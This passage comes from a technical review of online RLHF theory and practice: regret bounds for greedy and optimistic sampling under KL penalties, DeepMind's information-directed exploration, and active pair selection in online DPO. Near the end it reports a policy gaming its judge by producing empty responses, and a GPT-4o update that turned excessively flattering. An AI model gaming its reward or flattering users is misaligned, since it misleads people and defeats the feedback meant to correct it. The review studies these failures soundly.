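Here J⋆(r) is the highest value that the KL-penalised objective could reach if r were the true reward, and α sets the weight of the bonus. Among reward functions that fit people's choices about equally well, the learner therefore favors one with a high J⋆(r). Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so without the term with π_c, a fixed "calibration" policy, the learner could inflate the bonus by adding the same constant to every reward.

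The exact solution from the first section turns this bonus into a simpler formula. Let π_r be the best policy for r. Then J⋆(r) is β · log Z, while r itself is β · log(π_r/π₀) + β · log Z. The two log Z terms cancel, leaving

bonus = −α · β · (average of log(π_r(y) / π₀(y)) under π_c).

This contains only policy probabilities, so a learner can add it to the DPO loss without a separate reward model. According to Li and Yan, XPO and a similar method called SELM correspond to using the reference policy as π_c. The bonus is then α · β · KL(π₀, π_r), which is zero for the reference policy and grows as the learner moves probability away from that policy's usual responses. The comparisons limit this shift, because giving a high reward to a response that people keep rejecting lowers the likelihood of the data.

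### Comparisons that leave the uncertainty in place

Li and Yan found that optimism in these methods leads the learner to generate responses whose reward is uncertain relative to π_c, but that the comparisons it collects may not reduce that uncertainty.

Their first example is for VPO. Response A has a reward of 1, and responses B and C have rewards of 0. The reference policy picks among them uniformly, and π_c usually picks A. With probability 4/9, neither of the first two responses is A, so the first comparison gives no information about how A compares with the others. The optimistic learner then assumes that A has a reward of 0 and that B or C has the highest possible reward, r_max. Its next policy gives A a probability of at most e^(−r_max/β), so it almost certainly keeps comparing B and C. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the learner loses at least ½ in every round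 from round 2 until round e^(r_max/β)/2. That is about 11,000 rounds when r_max/β is 10 and about 240 million when it is 20.

An obvious fix is to draw the second response from π_c, so that comparisons test the uncertainty rewarded by the bonus. Li and Yan's second example shows how this can fail when π_c is the reference policy, as they take it to be in XPO and SELM. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 10 and 8, a poor one has 0, and the reference policy writes each good response once in 20,000 attempts. The second response is then nearly always the poor one, which loses to the better good response 99.995% of the time and to the other 99.97% of the time. After seeing the good responses win every comparison, the learner gives both the maximum reward and cannot tell them apart. At β = 1, it loses about 0.34 per round from this mistake. Li and Yan's theorem guarantees only a 1-in-64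 chance that the learner loses at least 0.01 per round for about 11,000 rounds.

The weak opponent causes the problem in the second example. Maximum likelihood alone would give both good responses the top score on the same data, so the bonus is not the cause. SE-POPO solves this problem by replacing the opponent in stages.

Li and Yan's own algorithm uses the previous round's policy both as π_c and as the opponent. They prove that its regret grows at most as

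T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

multiplied by factors that are only polynomial in the number of responses and the range of rewards. InstructGPT's β = 0.02 gives an exponent of about 0.505, close to the usual square root, while β = 1 gives 2/3. The bound also depends on how rare the reference policy makes the responses that people strongly prefer, but a weak penalty nearly removes this dependence. If a preferred response is a million times rarer than a worse one, the extra factor at β = 0.02 is (10^6)^0.02, or about 1.3.

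The theorem covers only a single prompt, and its bound grows with at least the square of the number of responses, so it can't be applied directly to text. Oddly, a stronger penalty makes the rate worse. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factors from RLHF bounds requires accepting a slower rate. Other researchers have found that the penalty can make learning much faster.

### Why the penalty can speed up learning

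Without a penalty, an error in the estimated reward can reduce the reward earned by as much as the error. If two responses differ in reward by 0.1 and the estimated difference is off by slightly more than that, the learner may pick the wrong one every time and lose 0.1 per round. With the penalty, both the learner's policy and the best policy mix the two responses, and a small error shifts the mixture only slightly. This lowers the objective very little because the objective is flat near its maximum. For two responses with equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, an error of e in their estimated difference lowers the objective by about η · e²/8. At η = 1, an error of 0.1 lowers it by about 0.00125, and half that error lowers it by a quarter as much.

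This changes the rate because estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√t after t rounds. If the loss is proportional to the error, the losses over T rounds add up to about 2√T, which is 2,000 for a million rounds. If it is proportional to the squared error, the losses are proportional to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, which add up to about log T, or roughly 14 for a million rounds.

The squared error helps only if the learner's data cover the responses that matter. Wu and colleagues show that the penalty also ensures this. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The exact solution multiplies each reference probability by a number between 1 and e^η, then divides by Z(x), which lies in the same range. So the optimal policy for any such reward function gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. At η = 1, a response that the reference policy writes 1% of the time keeps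 a probability between 0.37% and 2.7%, whatever the learner's current estimate of its reward.

The probabilities that any two of these policies give to a response differ by a factor of at most e^(2η), which is 7.4 at η = 1. Feedback on one policy's responses is therefore informative about all the others. In the boat problem, by contrast, the best policy makes the winning sequence of moves about a million times as often as a random policy does.

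Part of the gain comes from a less ambitious target. Even if the response in the 1% example is excellent, the best regularised policy produces it at most 2.7% of the time, so the learner needs to raise its probability only slightly.

### Greedy sampling

Zhao and colleagues proved the first logarithmic bound on KL-regularised regret for general reward functions, using an optimism bonus. Wu and colleagues then showed that the bonus is unnecessary. Their algorithm draws one response from the optimal policy for its current reward estimate and the other from the reference policy. A person compares the two, and the algorithm refits the reward by maximum likelihood. For a fixed η, regret grows as the eluder dimension times log T.

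They also have a result for a fixed dataset, with no pessimism. The greedy policy comes within ε of the best regularised policy after

6η · e^(2η+1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons, where N is the number of reward functions under consideration, δ is the probability of failure, and C measures how well the data cover the reference policy's responses. C is 1 if the data come from the reference policy itself. With N = 1,000, δ = 5% and ε = 0.01, this is about 120,000 comparisons at η = 1. The requirement grows as 1/ε, so halving the error takes only twice the data.

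Both results extend to preferences that no reward function can represent. For example, people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no response is best. The target is then a policy that no other policy beats on average, after subtracting the KL penalty for each. That policy is the equilibrium of a game between two policies.

The bound for online learning still contains the eluder dimension, which can be enormous for flexible reward models. Zichen Wang, Haoyang Hong and Huazheng Wang removed it in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026). They first consider a learner that sees a noisy reward between 0 and 1 for each response. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of greedy sampling is at most of order

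η · e^(2η) · log T · log(N · T / δ).

The proof first shows that the loss in round t is at most η · S_t, where S_t is the average squared error of the current reward estimate. The average is over responses from an intermediate policy, whose reward function is a weighted average of the estimated and true rewards.

The next step bounds S_t. The learner fits its estimate to past data by least squares, so its squared errors on past rounds can't be large. If we average each round's error over all the responses that round's policy might have written, the total is at most 72 · log(2N · T³/δ). Those policies differ from the intermediate policy, but by a factor of at most e^(2η) on any response. S_t is therefore at most e^(2η) times the average error over the t − 1 past rounds:

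S_t ≤ e^(2η) · 72 · log(2N · T³/δ) / (t − 1).

The last step sums this over all rounds. The terms 1/(t − 1) sum to at most 1 + log T, which gives the bound. Earlier proofs needed the eluder dimension to limit how often the learner's prediction for a new response could be far off despite its past data. Here the bounded ratio between policies limits these errors instead.

Wang, Hong and Wang extend the result to comparisons, using the same algorithm as Wu and colleagues. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the bound has the same order as for direct rewards. For general preferences, e^(3η) replaces e^(2η). The bound no longer depends on the eluder dimension, but it still depends on log N, where N is the size of the reward class. For a reward network with a billion 16-bit weights, log N is about 11 billion.

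### The price of a weak penalty

The factor e^(2η) grows very fast with η. The proof for direct rewards gives explicit constants, so we can calculate when the bound becomes informative. The last column below shows how many rounds it takes for the bound to fall below the most that any learner of this kind could lose, which is at most ½ per round at η = 1 and 2 per round for weaker penalties. These figures assume only 1,000 candidate reward functions and δ = 5%.

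| η | β | e^(2η) | Rounds before the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 800,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 × 10^8 | 7 × 10^14 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 2 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 50 (InstructGPT) | 0.02 | 3 × 10^43 | 2 × 10^51 |

Wu and colleagues' bound for a fixed dataset has the same problem. It rises from 120,000 comparisons at η = 1 to 8 × 10^13 at η = 10.

A loose proof does not explain all of this. Suppose response A succeeds 80% of the time and B 60%, the reference policy writes them equally often, and the learner sees only whether each attempt succeeds. If the first attempt with A fails, the learner estimates A's reward as 0, while its estimate for B settles near 0.6. Greedy sampling then gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(0.6η)). At η = 1, this is 35%, and the learner soon corrects its estimate. At η = 10, it tries A about once in 400 rounds, and at η = 50, about once in 10^13.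 The reference policy has excellent coverage, since it writes the better response half the time, but at large η a single early failure is enough to make the learner almost stop trying that response.

An optimistic learner avoids this trap. In the algorithm that Ji and colleagues analyse, the bonus for a response tried n times is √(2 · log(T · K/δ) / n), where K is the number of possible responses. For a million rounds and δ = 5%, A's estimate would stay at its maximum until the learner had tried A at least 35 times. Drawing a second response from the reference policy, as Wu and colleagues do, also avoids the trap, because A still appears half the time. But when the reference policy rarely writes good responses, the second response is usually a weak opponent, as in Li and Yan's second example.

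Optimism also has a regret bound without the exponential factor. For direct rewards, Zhao and colleagues' optimistic algorithm has regret of order η · d · log(N · T/δ), where d is the eluder dimension. Wang, Hong and Wang compared this with their own bound for greedy sampling. They concluded that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when e^(2η) · log T is below d, and optimism has the better one when it is above. Ignoring constants, over a million rounds e^(2η) · log T equals d at η ≈ 1 for d = 100, at η ≈ 3.3 for d = 10,000 and at η ≈ 5.6 for d = 1,000,000. At η = 50, d would have to exceed about 4 × 10^44 for greedy sampling to have the better bound.

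Their simulation shows the same pattern on a tiny problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than optimism at small and moderate η, but optimism eventually did better as η rose towards 2,000. Wu and colleagues simulated a problem with six responses and comparisons instead of direct rewards. At η = 1, the greedy learner's regret grew at a similar rate to the optimistic learners' but ended up slightly higher. Different bonus sizes may explain why the two simulations disagree, since a large bonus wastes rounds on responses already found to be poor.

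Wang, Hong and Wang also give optimistic algorithms for comparisons, with regret linear in η and logarithmic in T. This seems to count against Li and Yan's conjecture that removing the exponential requires a slower rate. But the result assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and a wider range could bring back a factor exponential in the range.

Even with optimism, regret doesn't stay logarithmic if the penalty is too weak for the length of training. Ji and colleagues worked out the regret almost exactly for direct rewards and a single prompt. While η is below √(T/K), their algorithm's regret is of order η · K · log²T, and no algorithm can improve on η · K · log T in the worst case. Above that threshold, regret grows as √(K · T), as it would with no penalty. With η = 50 and only 1,000 possible responses, the logarithmic regime begins after about 2.5 million rounds.

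The fast rate is not specific to the KL divergence. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, proved that the loss of a greedy policy is quadratic in the estimation error for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upward at least as steeply as some parabola. Their regret bound grows as η · d⁴ · (log T)², with no exponential in η, but it assumes that the available responses cover the features well. A penalty other than KL may let the policy drop some responses altogether, in which case the limited ratio to the reference policy no longer provides coverage.

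### Judging only the top-ranked response

A laboratory may not need to learn the whole randomised policy. If it uses the reward model to rank responses and keeps the top-ranked one, all that matters is whether the model ranks the best response first. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, measures this with temperature-zero regret, which in each round is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response that the fitted model ranks highest. The learner still collects feedback with its randomised greedy policy.

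By this measure, greedy sampling has bounded regret, meaning the total loss never exceeds a fixed constant however long training runs. With a fixed set of comparisons from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Both results assume that the best response to each prompt beats every other response by at least a fixed margin. Once the reward estimates are accurate to within half that margin, the top-ranked response is correct and the loss is zero. The chance of a larger error falls exponentially. If, for example, a wrong choice adds 1 to the regret and its probability starts at 1 and halves every 100 rounds, the expected total is about 145, even over infinitely many rounds.

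A weak penalty is a problem here too, because Kang's constant can grow as fast as e^(8η) for pairwise comparisons and rewards between 0 and 1. That is about 3,000 at η = 1 and 5 × 10^34 at η = 10.

The margin assumption is also very restrictive, because it must hold for every reward function the learner might fit, not only the true one. If a reward model's weights can change continuously from a setting that ranks response A first to one that ranks response B first, the top response must change somewhere along the way, and at that point two responses tie. An ordinary linear or neural reward model can therefore satisfy the assumption only if all its possible settings agree on the best response, in which case there is nothing to learn. The theorem makes sense for a finite list of candidate reward functions that each have a clear best response.

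Kang acknowledges that the paper's own simulation breaks the assumption, because one of the reward functions the learner could fit gives all six responses the same reward. A margin was hard to get even for the true reward. The code generated random problems until the best response led by at least 0.2 for all 20,000 prompts, which took 47 tries. Margins between real responses are likely to be smaller, because changing one word often produces a response that is almost exactly as good. In the simulation, the top-ranked response was nearly always correct well before round 100 for η between 1 and 3. The theorem doesn't explain this result, but the result suggests that greedy sampling can identify the best response quickly when it clearly beats the others.

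### What this means for real penalties

Li and Yan cite InstructGPT's best values of β as around 0.01 to 0.02, which puts η between 50 and 100. The gap between these values and the useful range of the greedy bounds is even wider than it looks, because the bounds assume a reward range of 1. If people prefer the best response to the worst 99.9% of the time, the range is about 7, so η = 50 makes the e^(2η) term as large as η = 350 would with a range of 1.

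Some training runs have no KL term, including some of Yue and colleagues' runs with GRPO. In these runs η is infinite, so the best policy no longer has to be random, and the greedy bounds on KL-regularised regret become infinite. ProRL has a KL term, but it periodically resets the reference policy, so the limit of e^η applies only between resets and the total change can be much larger.

These theorems therefore can't explain why pipelines with a weak KL penalty, or none, work. The base model's coverage and the limited length of training probably explain more. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, stopping PPO early worked like a KL penalty, so a short run may keep a policy close to its starting point without an explicit penalty. A proof based on this would need a limit on how far the optimiser moves, and none of the greedy bounds includes one.

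## Does choosing and collecting feedback during training pay off?

The guarantees for greedy sampling assume that people judge new responses after every update of the policy, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from before reinforcement learning began. A laboratory that wants to move closer to the theory must decide whether people should compare responses written by the policy being trained, and whether to pick pairs of responses based on how much comparing them would teach. Experiments generally favor fresh responses from the current policy. The results on picking pairs conflict. In a large simulation at Google DeepMind, it helped a great deal, but in another study a month later, random pairs did about as well or better.

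### From one dataset to continuous collection

In offline RLHF, a fixed model writes all the responses, and people compare them before the policy starts training. In periodic RLHF, the laboratory pauses training from time to time, collects comparisons of the latest policy's responses, and trains again. In fully online RLHF, the reward model and the policy both change after every small batch of comparisons.

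Anthropic adopted the periodic approach early. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes updating reward models and policies with new human feedback about once a week. Meta collected the data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

Commercial data collection still works in a similar way. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes vendors that deliver comparisons in weekly batches over a typical six-week contract. A small contract costs about $500,000, and buyers may have to book raters weeks ahead. Practitioners call such data "on-policy" in a looser sense than theorists do, meaning that the responses come from the current family of models, not from the exact policy that the next update will change.

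### The DeepMind experiment

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared all three approaches and added a fourth that also chooses which pairs of responses to compare. Each approach started from the same fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and could use up to 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison per prompt. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback replaced human raters. It scored both responses and sampled a choice using the Bradley–Terry probability. Choices arrived in batches of 64.

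| Method | Who writes the compared responses | How the pair is picked | Changes of writer in the first 20,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | At random | 0 |
| Periodic | The policy from the end of the last period | At random | 0 |
| Online | The current policy | At random from 16 responses | About 312 |
| Information-directed | The current policy | Greatest disagreement among 16 responses | About 312 |

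The periodic method has a zero because each period lasted 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. At the end of each period, it retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from the original model, the approach Wolf and colleagues found to work best.

Asghari and colleagues trained the policy with a variation of REINFORCE. For a response Y paired with a response Y′, the learning signal is p − ½, where p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that Y would beat Y′. The update includes each pair in both orders, so training raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one. A penalty keeps the policy close to an "anchor", a moving average of its past weights, rather than to a fixed reference policy.

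### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online algorithms often improved for a while and then collapsed, with the win rate falling sharply as training went on. A developer can go back to a checkpoint from before the collapse or delay it with a lower learning rate, but Asghari and colleagues found that both remedies gave worse results than their own. They added a small positive constant ε, the "affirmative nudge", to every learning signal:

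p − ½ + ε.

Suppose the reward model gives Y an 80% chance of beating Y′. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.3 for Y and −0.3 for Y′. With an illustrative value of ε = 0.05, they become +0.35 and −0.25. Training then pushes sampled responses up slightly more than it pushes them down.

Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge prevents the collapse but do not explain why. Their experiment sampled candidate responses from only the five most likely tokens at each step. With this sampling, a constant reward raises the total probability of those five tokens on average. If the responses came from the full policy, the constant would cancel out on average, as equal rewards for every episode do in PPO. The nudge may therefore work by keeping probability from shifting to unlikely tokens, which the sampler never picks and the raters never see. The paper does not test this explanation.

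### Picking the pair that the ensemble disagrees about

The information-directed method adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. Each network has a part with fixed random weights and a part that learns from the comparisons. The random parts make the networks disagree where data are scarce. These additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Every member of the ensemble predicts the probability that the first response in a pair would win, and the algorithm asks for a comparison of the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. Three cases show what this rule favors:

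| Pair | Predictions of the 100 members | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known tie | All 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Unknown winner | Half say 10%, half say 90% | 50% | 0.16 |
| Known winner | All 95% | 95% | 0 |

The rule picks the second pair. A rule based only on the average prediction could not distinguish this pair from the known tie, where a choice would be a coin flip that gives the reward model almost no information. PR-LSVI uses similar disagreement to decide whether to request feedback at all, whereas Asghari and colleagues' algorithm requests feedback on every prompt and decides only which two responses to show.

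In one example, a prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection wastes many comparisons on pairs that give the same answer. If 14 of 16 responses gave one answer and two gave the other, a random pair would contain both answers only 23% of the time.

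### How much of the gain comes from picking pairs?

Asghari and colleagues measured success by the win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed method matched offline RLHF with 200,000, a more than tenfold gain in data efficiency. They put the gains from earlier work on active exploration at twofold to fivefold.

The tenfold figure is for all the changes combined, and the paper gives only curves, with no table of win rates, so each change's share of the gain is hard to calculate exactly. According to The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the curves show that plain online and periodic RLHF both help but do not close the gap. Choosing which pairs to get feedback on therefore seems to add a substantial gain beyond that from collecting feedback online.

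The comparison between the online and information-directed methods is fairly well controlled, because both collect responses from the current policy, use the nudge and train the policy in a similar way. The information-directed reward model has a slightly more complex final stage, but Asghari and colleagues report that adding this stage to the other methods did not improve them.

The gap between the offline and online methods is harder to interpret because the online method also has the nudge and trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, while the offline method uses random pairs. Some of the apparent benefit of fresh comparisons may therefore come from better use of the reward model. We can't tell from the periodic curve whether this is so, because the periodic method was still collecting responses from the starting model at 20,000 choices. Asghari and colleagues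 say that shorter periods work better but require more retraining.

### The thousandfold projection

The paper's summary also gives a figure of 1,000, which is a forecast. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after n choices with the curve

w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. They then extended the curves and concluded that a million choices with their algorithm would match a billion with offline RLHF.

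The forecast is very sensitive to b. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for offline RLHF. A ratio of 1.9 would give a gain of about 340 at a million choices, and a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500. The forecast also assumes that the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as much data as anyone collected in the experiment.

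The formula assumes that each method's win rate approaches 100% given enough data. That is doubtful for offline RLHF, because comparisons of the starting model's responses may never cover the best ones. If the offline win rate levels off below 100%, no number of labels would let the offline method match the online one, and the ratio would be meaningless. The tenfold result doesn't depend on this assumption.

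### Simulated raters

The experiment used a simulator instead of human raters, which made it possible to collect hundreds of thousands of choices. Asghari and colleagues argue that because the simulator is much larger than the policy, its preferences are complex enough for the results to carry over to people. But the simulator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model by construction and come from a single consistent scoring rule. Real raters differ from one another, get tired and misread long answers. An ensemble could wrongly treat some of the disagreement between raters as something it can learn.

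The same simulator also judged the final policies. This is still a fair test of how efficiently each method learns the simulator's preferences, but it can't show whether a policy exploits the simulator's faults. If the simulator overrates long or confident answers, for example, the method that learns to produce such answers soonest looks the most efficient. The gold reward models used in studies of overoptimization have the same limitation.

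People would also have to answer quickly. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 means updating the policy about 312 times, which would take six years at one delivery a week. Existing contracts are therefore much closer to the periodic method. Fully online collection would need raters who compare a live model's responses as it trains, or a product whose users supply the comparisons.

### Random pairs in online DPO

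In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in online DPO, which has no separate reward model. They used Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and three sets of 10,000 examples covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Instead of people, the judges were a small, weak reward model based on DeBERTa, a stronger one called Skywork, a safety-focused one called Beaver, and three sizes of GPT-5.

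Their selection rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated as the average of −log π(y | x) over the policy's responses. From these, it then takes the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, β · log(π/π₀). They compared this rule with picking pairs at random, using the same number of labels.

Across the 27 combinations of task, policy and judge, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between the three runs of each method. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection brings little or no benefit, but with the GPT-5 judges it was consistently worse:

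| Task | Policy | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

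A win rate of 50% means no improvement on the starting model, so active selection achieved almost nothing in the last three rows. Each cycle of querying and updating also took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The extra three minutes on one GPU seem hard to justify when a program supplies the labels. They might be worthwhile to save an expert's time, but only if selection reduced the number of labels, and here it did not.

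Oh and colleagues also ran seven standard benchmarks to check whether the policies had kept their general abilities, and some had not. When Gemma-2B trained with the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%. The judge apparently scored empty responses higher than the starting model's answers to risky questions.

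Active selection sometimes seemed to prevent such collapses. On the harmlessness task with the DeBERTa judge, Gemma-2B lost 12.4 points on the benchmarks with random selection and only 0.4 with active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make training more stable in fragile cases. However, on general instructions with the same judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. The spread of the results suggests that one collapsed run out of three caused most of that loss, so three runs are too few to say which method collapses more often.

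### Why the two studies disagree

The two papers tested very different selection rules. Entropy is high when the policy could word its response in many ways, even if all of them are equally good. The formula also sums entropy over tokens, so it favors prompts that lead to long responses. An ensemble is meant to estimate how much a comparison would change the learner's beliefs, which neither entropy nor the difference in implicit reward measures.

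Choosing the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward may even be counterproductive for DPO. A difference of 3 means the policy already implies a 95% chance that one response will win. DPO weights each update by the probability given to the wrong outcome, so if the judge agrees with the policy, the weight is only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no difference. The pair gets a large weight only if the judge prefers the other response. At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every difference is zero and the second stage has no basis for choosing.

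The choice of prompts also matters. Asghari and colleagues took a comparison from every prompt, so their selection could not narrow the range of topics. Oh and colleagues' rule drops prompts with low entropy, and random selection may have outperformed it partly because it kept the original mix of prompts.

A separate reward model makes each well-chosen comparison more valuable. In Asghari and colleagues' method, training the reward model on one pair changes its scores for many responses that nobody has compared, including responses to new prompts. In online DPO, by contrast, the policy learns only from the labeled pairs. When Asghari and colleagues tried training the policy without a reward model, their best attempt improved on offline RLHF but fell well short of their online method.

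Finally, Oh and colleagues used smaller policies, trained only a small set of added weights, and had fewer examples. They suggest that pretrained models need so little adjustment that random responses are informative enough, and that selection might help less with even stronger models. The DeepMind result with a 9-billion-parameter model is some evidence against this, but neither paper tested the other's rule.

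Other work also suggests that the rule for choosing responses matters. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, an earlier paper from the DeepMind group, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) found that performance depended heavily on both the uncertainty estimates and how the algorithm used them. They improved only the reward model and kept the language model fixed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used uncertainty estimates to choose responses for a preference dataset. In the best cases, they needed only one-sixth of the labels to match or beat fixed methods of choosing responses.

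Researchers disagree about which pairs are best to label. Melikidze and colleagues favor pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties, and one of the baselines in *CoAct* (2026) picks the pairs whose order the model is least certain about. The disagreement partly reflects different goals. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a choice gives about a reward difference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that choice. This is about five times as large at p = 50% as at p = 95%, so near-ties are efficient for measuring rewards. But when a policy learns directly from each label, near-ties train it on nearly random labels, while pairs with a large gap give it reliable ones.

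### Feedback loops in repeated training

Collecting responses from the current policy also changes what the policy learns. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed this with identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. IPO maximises the average probability that a response is preferred to responses from the policy that supplied the data, minus the KL penalty. The choice of that policy can therefore determine which response scores highest.

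Suppose response A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. If all three are equally common as opponents, A wins 51% of its comparisons on average and B wins 63% (counting a response against itself as 50%). IPO then prefers B, although A beats every alternative. A has the higher average only when C makes up less than 2.5% of the opponents. Sampling from an improving policy can help because the policy stops generating C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, IPO ranks the responses correctly whichever policy supplies the opponents.

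The risks appear when a laboratory repeats the process and also updates the reference policy. In a slightly simplified form, the update that Chen, He and colleagues study is

π_next(y) ∝ π(y)^g · π₀(y)^(1−g) · exp(η · w(y)),

where w(y) is the average probability that y beats an opponent. A share f of the opponents comes from the current policy π and the rest from a fixed source. The number g describes how closely the reference policy follows the current one: it stays fixed at g = 0, and the current policy replaces it in every round at g = 1.

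With two responses, one of which wins 60% of the time, each round adds 0.1η to the log-odds of the better one. A fixed reference policy wipes out this gain before the next round, but a moving one keeps a fraction g of it. Starting from equal probabilities with η = 1, the better response ends up with these probabilities:

| g | Long-run probability of the better response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 55.0% |
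| 0.9 | 73.1% |
| 0.99 | 99.995% |
| 1 | approaches 100% |

Moving the reference policy has the same long-run effect here as multiplying η by 1/(1 − g), so a penalty that looks strong in each round can be very weak over many rounds. Chen, He and colleagues prove that the same kind of concentration occurs with more responses when people's preferences follow a consistent order. If g = 1, the policy eventually gives all its probability to the top response.

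Preferences that form a cycle cause a different problem. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + m. The balanced policy gives each response a third of the probability, but it is unstable if

g² + m² · η² · f² / 3 > 1.

The policy then keeps shifting between the three responses. This happens once η exceeds about 17 if the reference policy is fixed, all opponents come from the current policy and the win rates are 60%. At η = 50, a laboratory could restore stability by taking about two-thirds of the opponents from the fixed source. Chen, He and colleagues also prove that, for any preferences, the policy settles if g and the product η · f are small enough. They find the same two kinds of failure in repeated DPO.

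Chen, He and colleagues illustrated the theory with ratings from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human judgements. In 118 sets of four responses with cyclic preferences, larger g or η · f led to stronger oscillation, and in 4,924 sets with a consistent order, it led to less varied policies. They calculated these results with the update formula and did not train a language model. The cycles are also partly artificial, because they compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, so one pair might depend on correctness and the next on length.

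Their result about moving reference policies is relevant to the DeepMind experiment, whose anchor follows the policy with a delay. The algorithm is different and the training run was limited, so the theorem doesn't imply that the policy would collapse. But the published measure could not detect a loss of variety, because it used only one response per prompt, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step. The method needs varied responses because an ensemble cannot find an informative pair among 16 nearly identical ones.

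### Feedback from live users

A chatbot with many users could in principle supply comparisons fast enough for fully online training. Lambert describes an early version of ChatGPT that showed users two responses and asked which they preferred. The two responses he received had almost identical content, the kind of comparison an uncertainty rule would avoid. Companies may use such choices for training or only to evaluate models. According to Lambert, Midjourney and other image generators show several images for each request and use people's selections to fine-tune their models with RLHF.

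In a live product, regret during learning means that users get worse answers, which they may act on. Picking the pair with the most uncertain outcome may mean showing a user a response that there is good reason to doubt.

Another danger is that adding user feedback may weaken the reward signals already in use. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its offline evaluations and tests with small groups of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly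 off.

OpenAI did not say that it chose responses for their uncertainty or updated the model continuously, so the case does not test either method. But it does show an error that more feedback of the same kind would not fix. If users reliably reward flattery, every model in an ensemble will learn to predict this, and the models will disagree less as the data grow. A rule that selects responses by disagreement would then stop selecting flattering ones for feedback.

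## Which assumptions of the theorems fail in real pipelines, and which ideas carry over?

Theorems about RLHF leave out misleading feedback, such as the user ratings that OpenAI partly blamed for GPT-4o's flattery. They assume that people's choices come from one true reward function and that the reward model can represent it. Most of them also assume perfect optimisation, and the regret bounds count the loss from every round of training. Laboratories depart from all of this:

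| Theorems assume | Laboratories | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function explains all choices | Pool the choices of people who disagree | The fitted reward depends on which pairs people compared |
| The models can represent the true reward and the best policy | Train networks of limited size | Some error remains however much data arrives |
| Every update finds the exact optimum | Take a limited number of gradient steps | A fixed shortfall per round makes regret grow in proportion to T |
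| Losses during training matter | Often train in private and release one model | A low-regret method may explore less than the laboratory would like |

### A preference cycle

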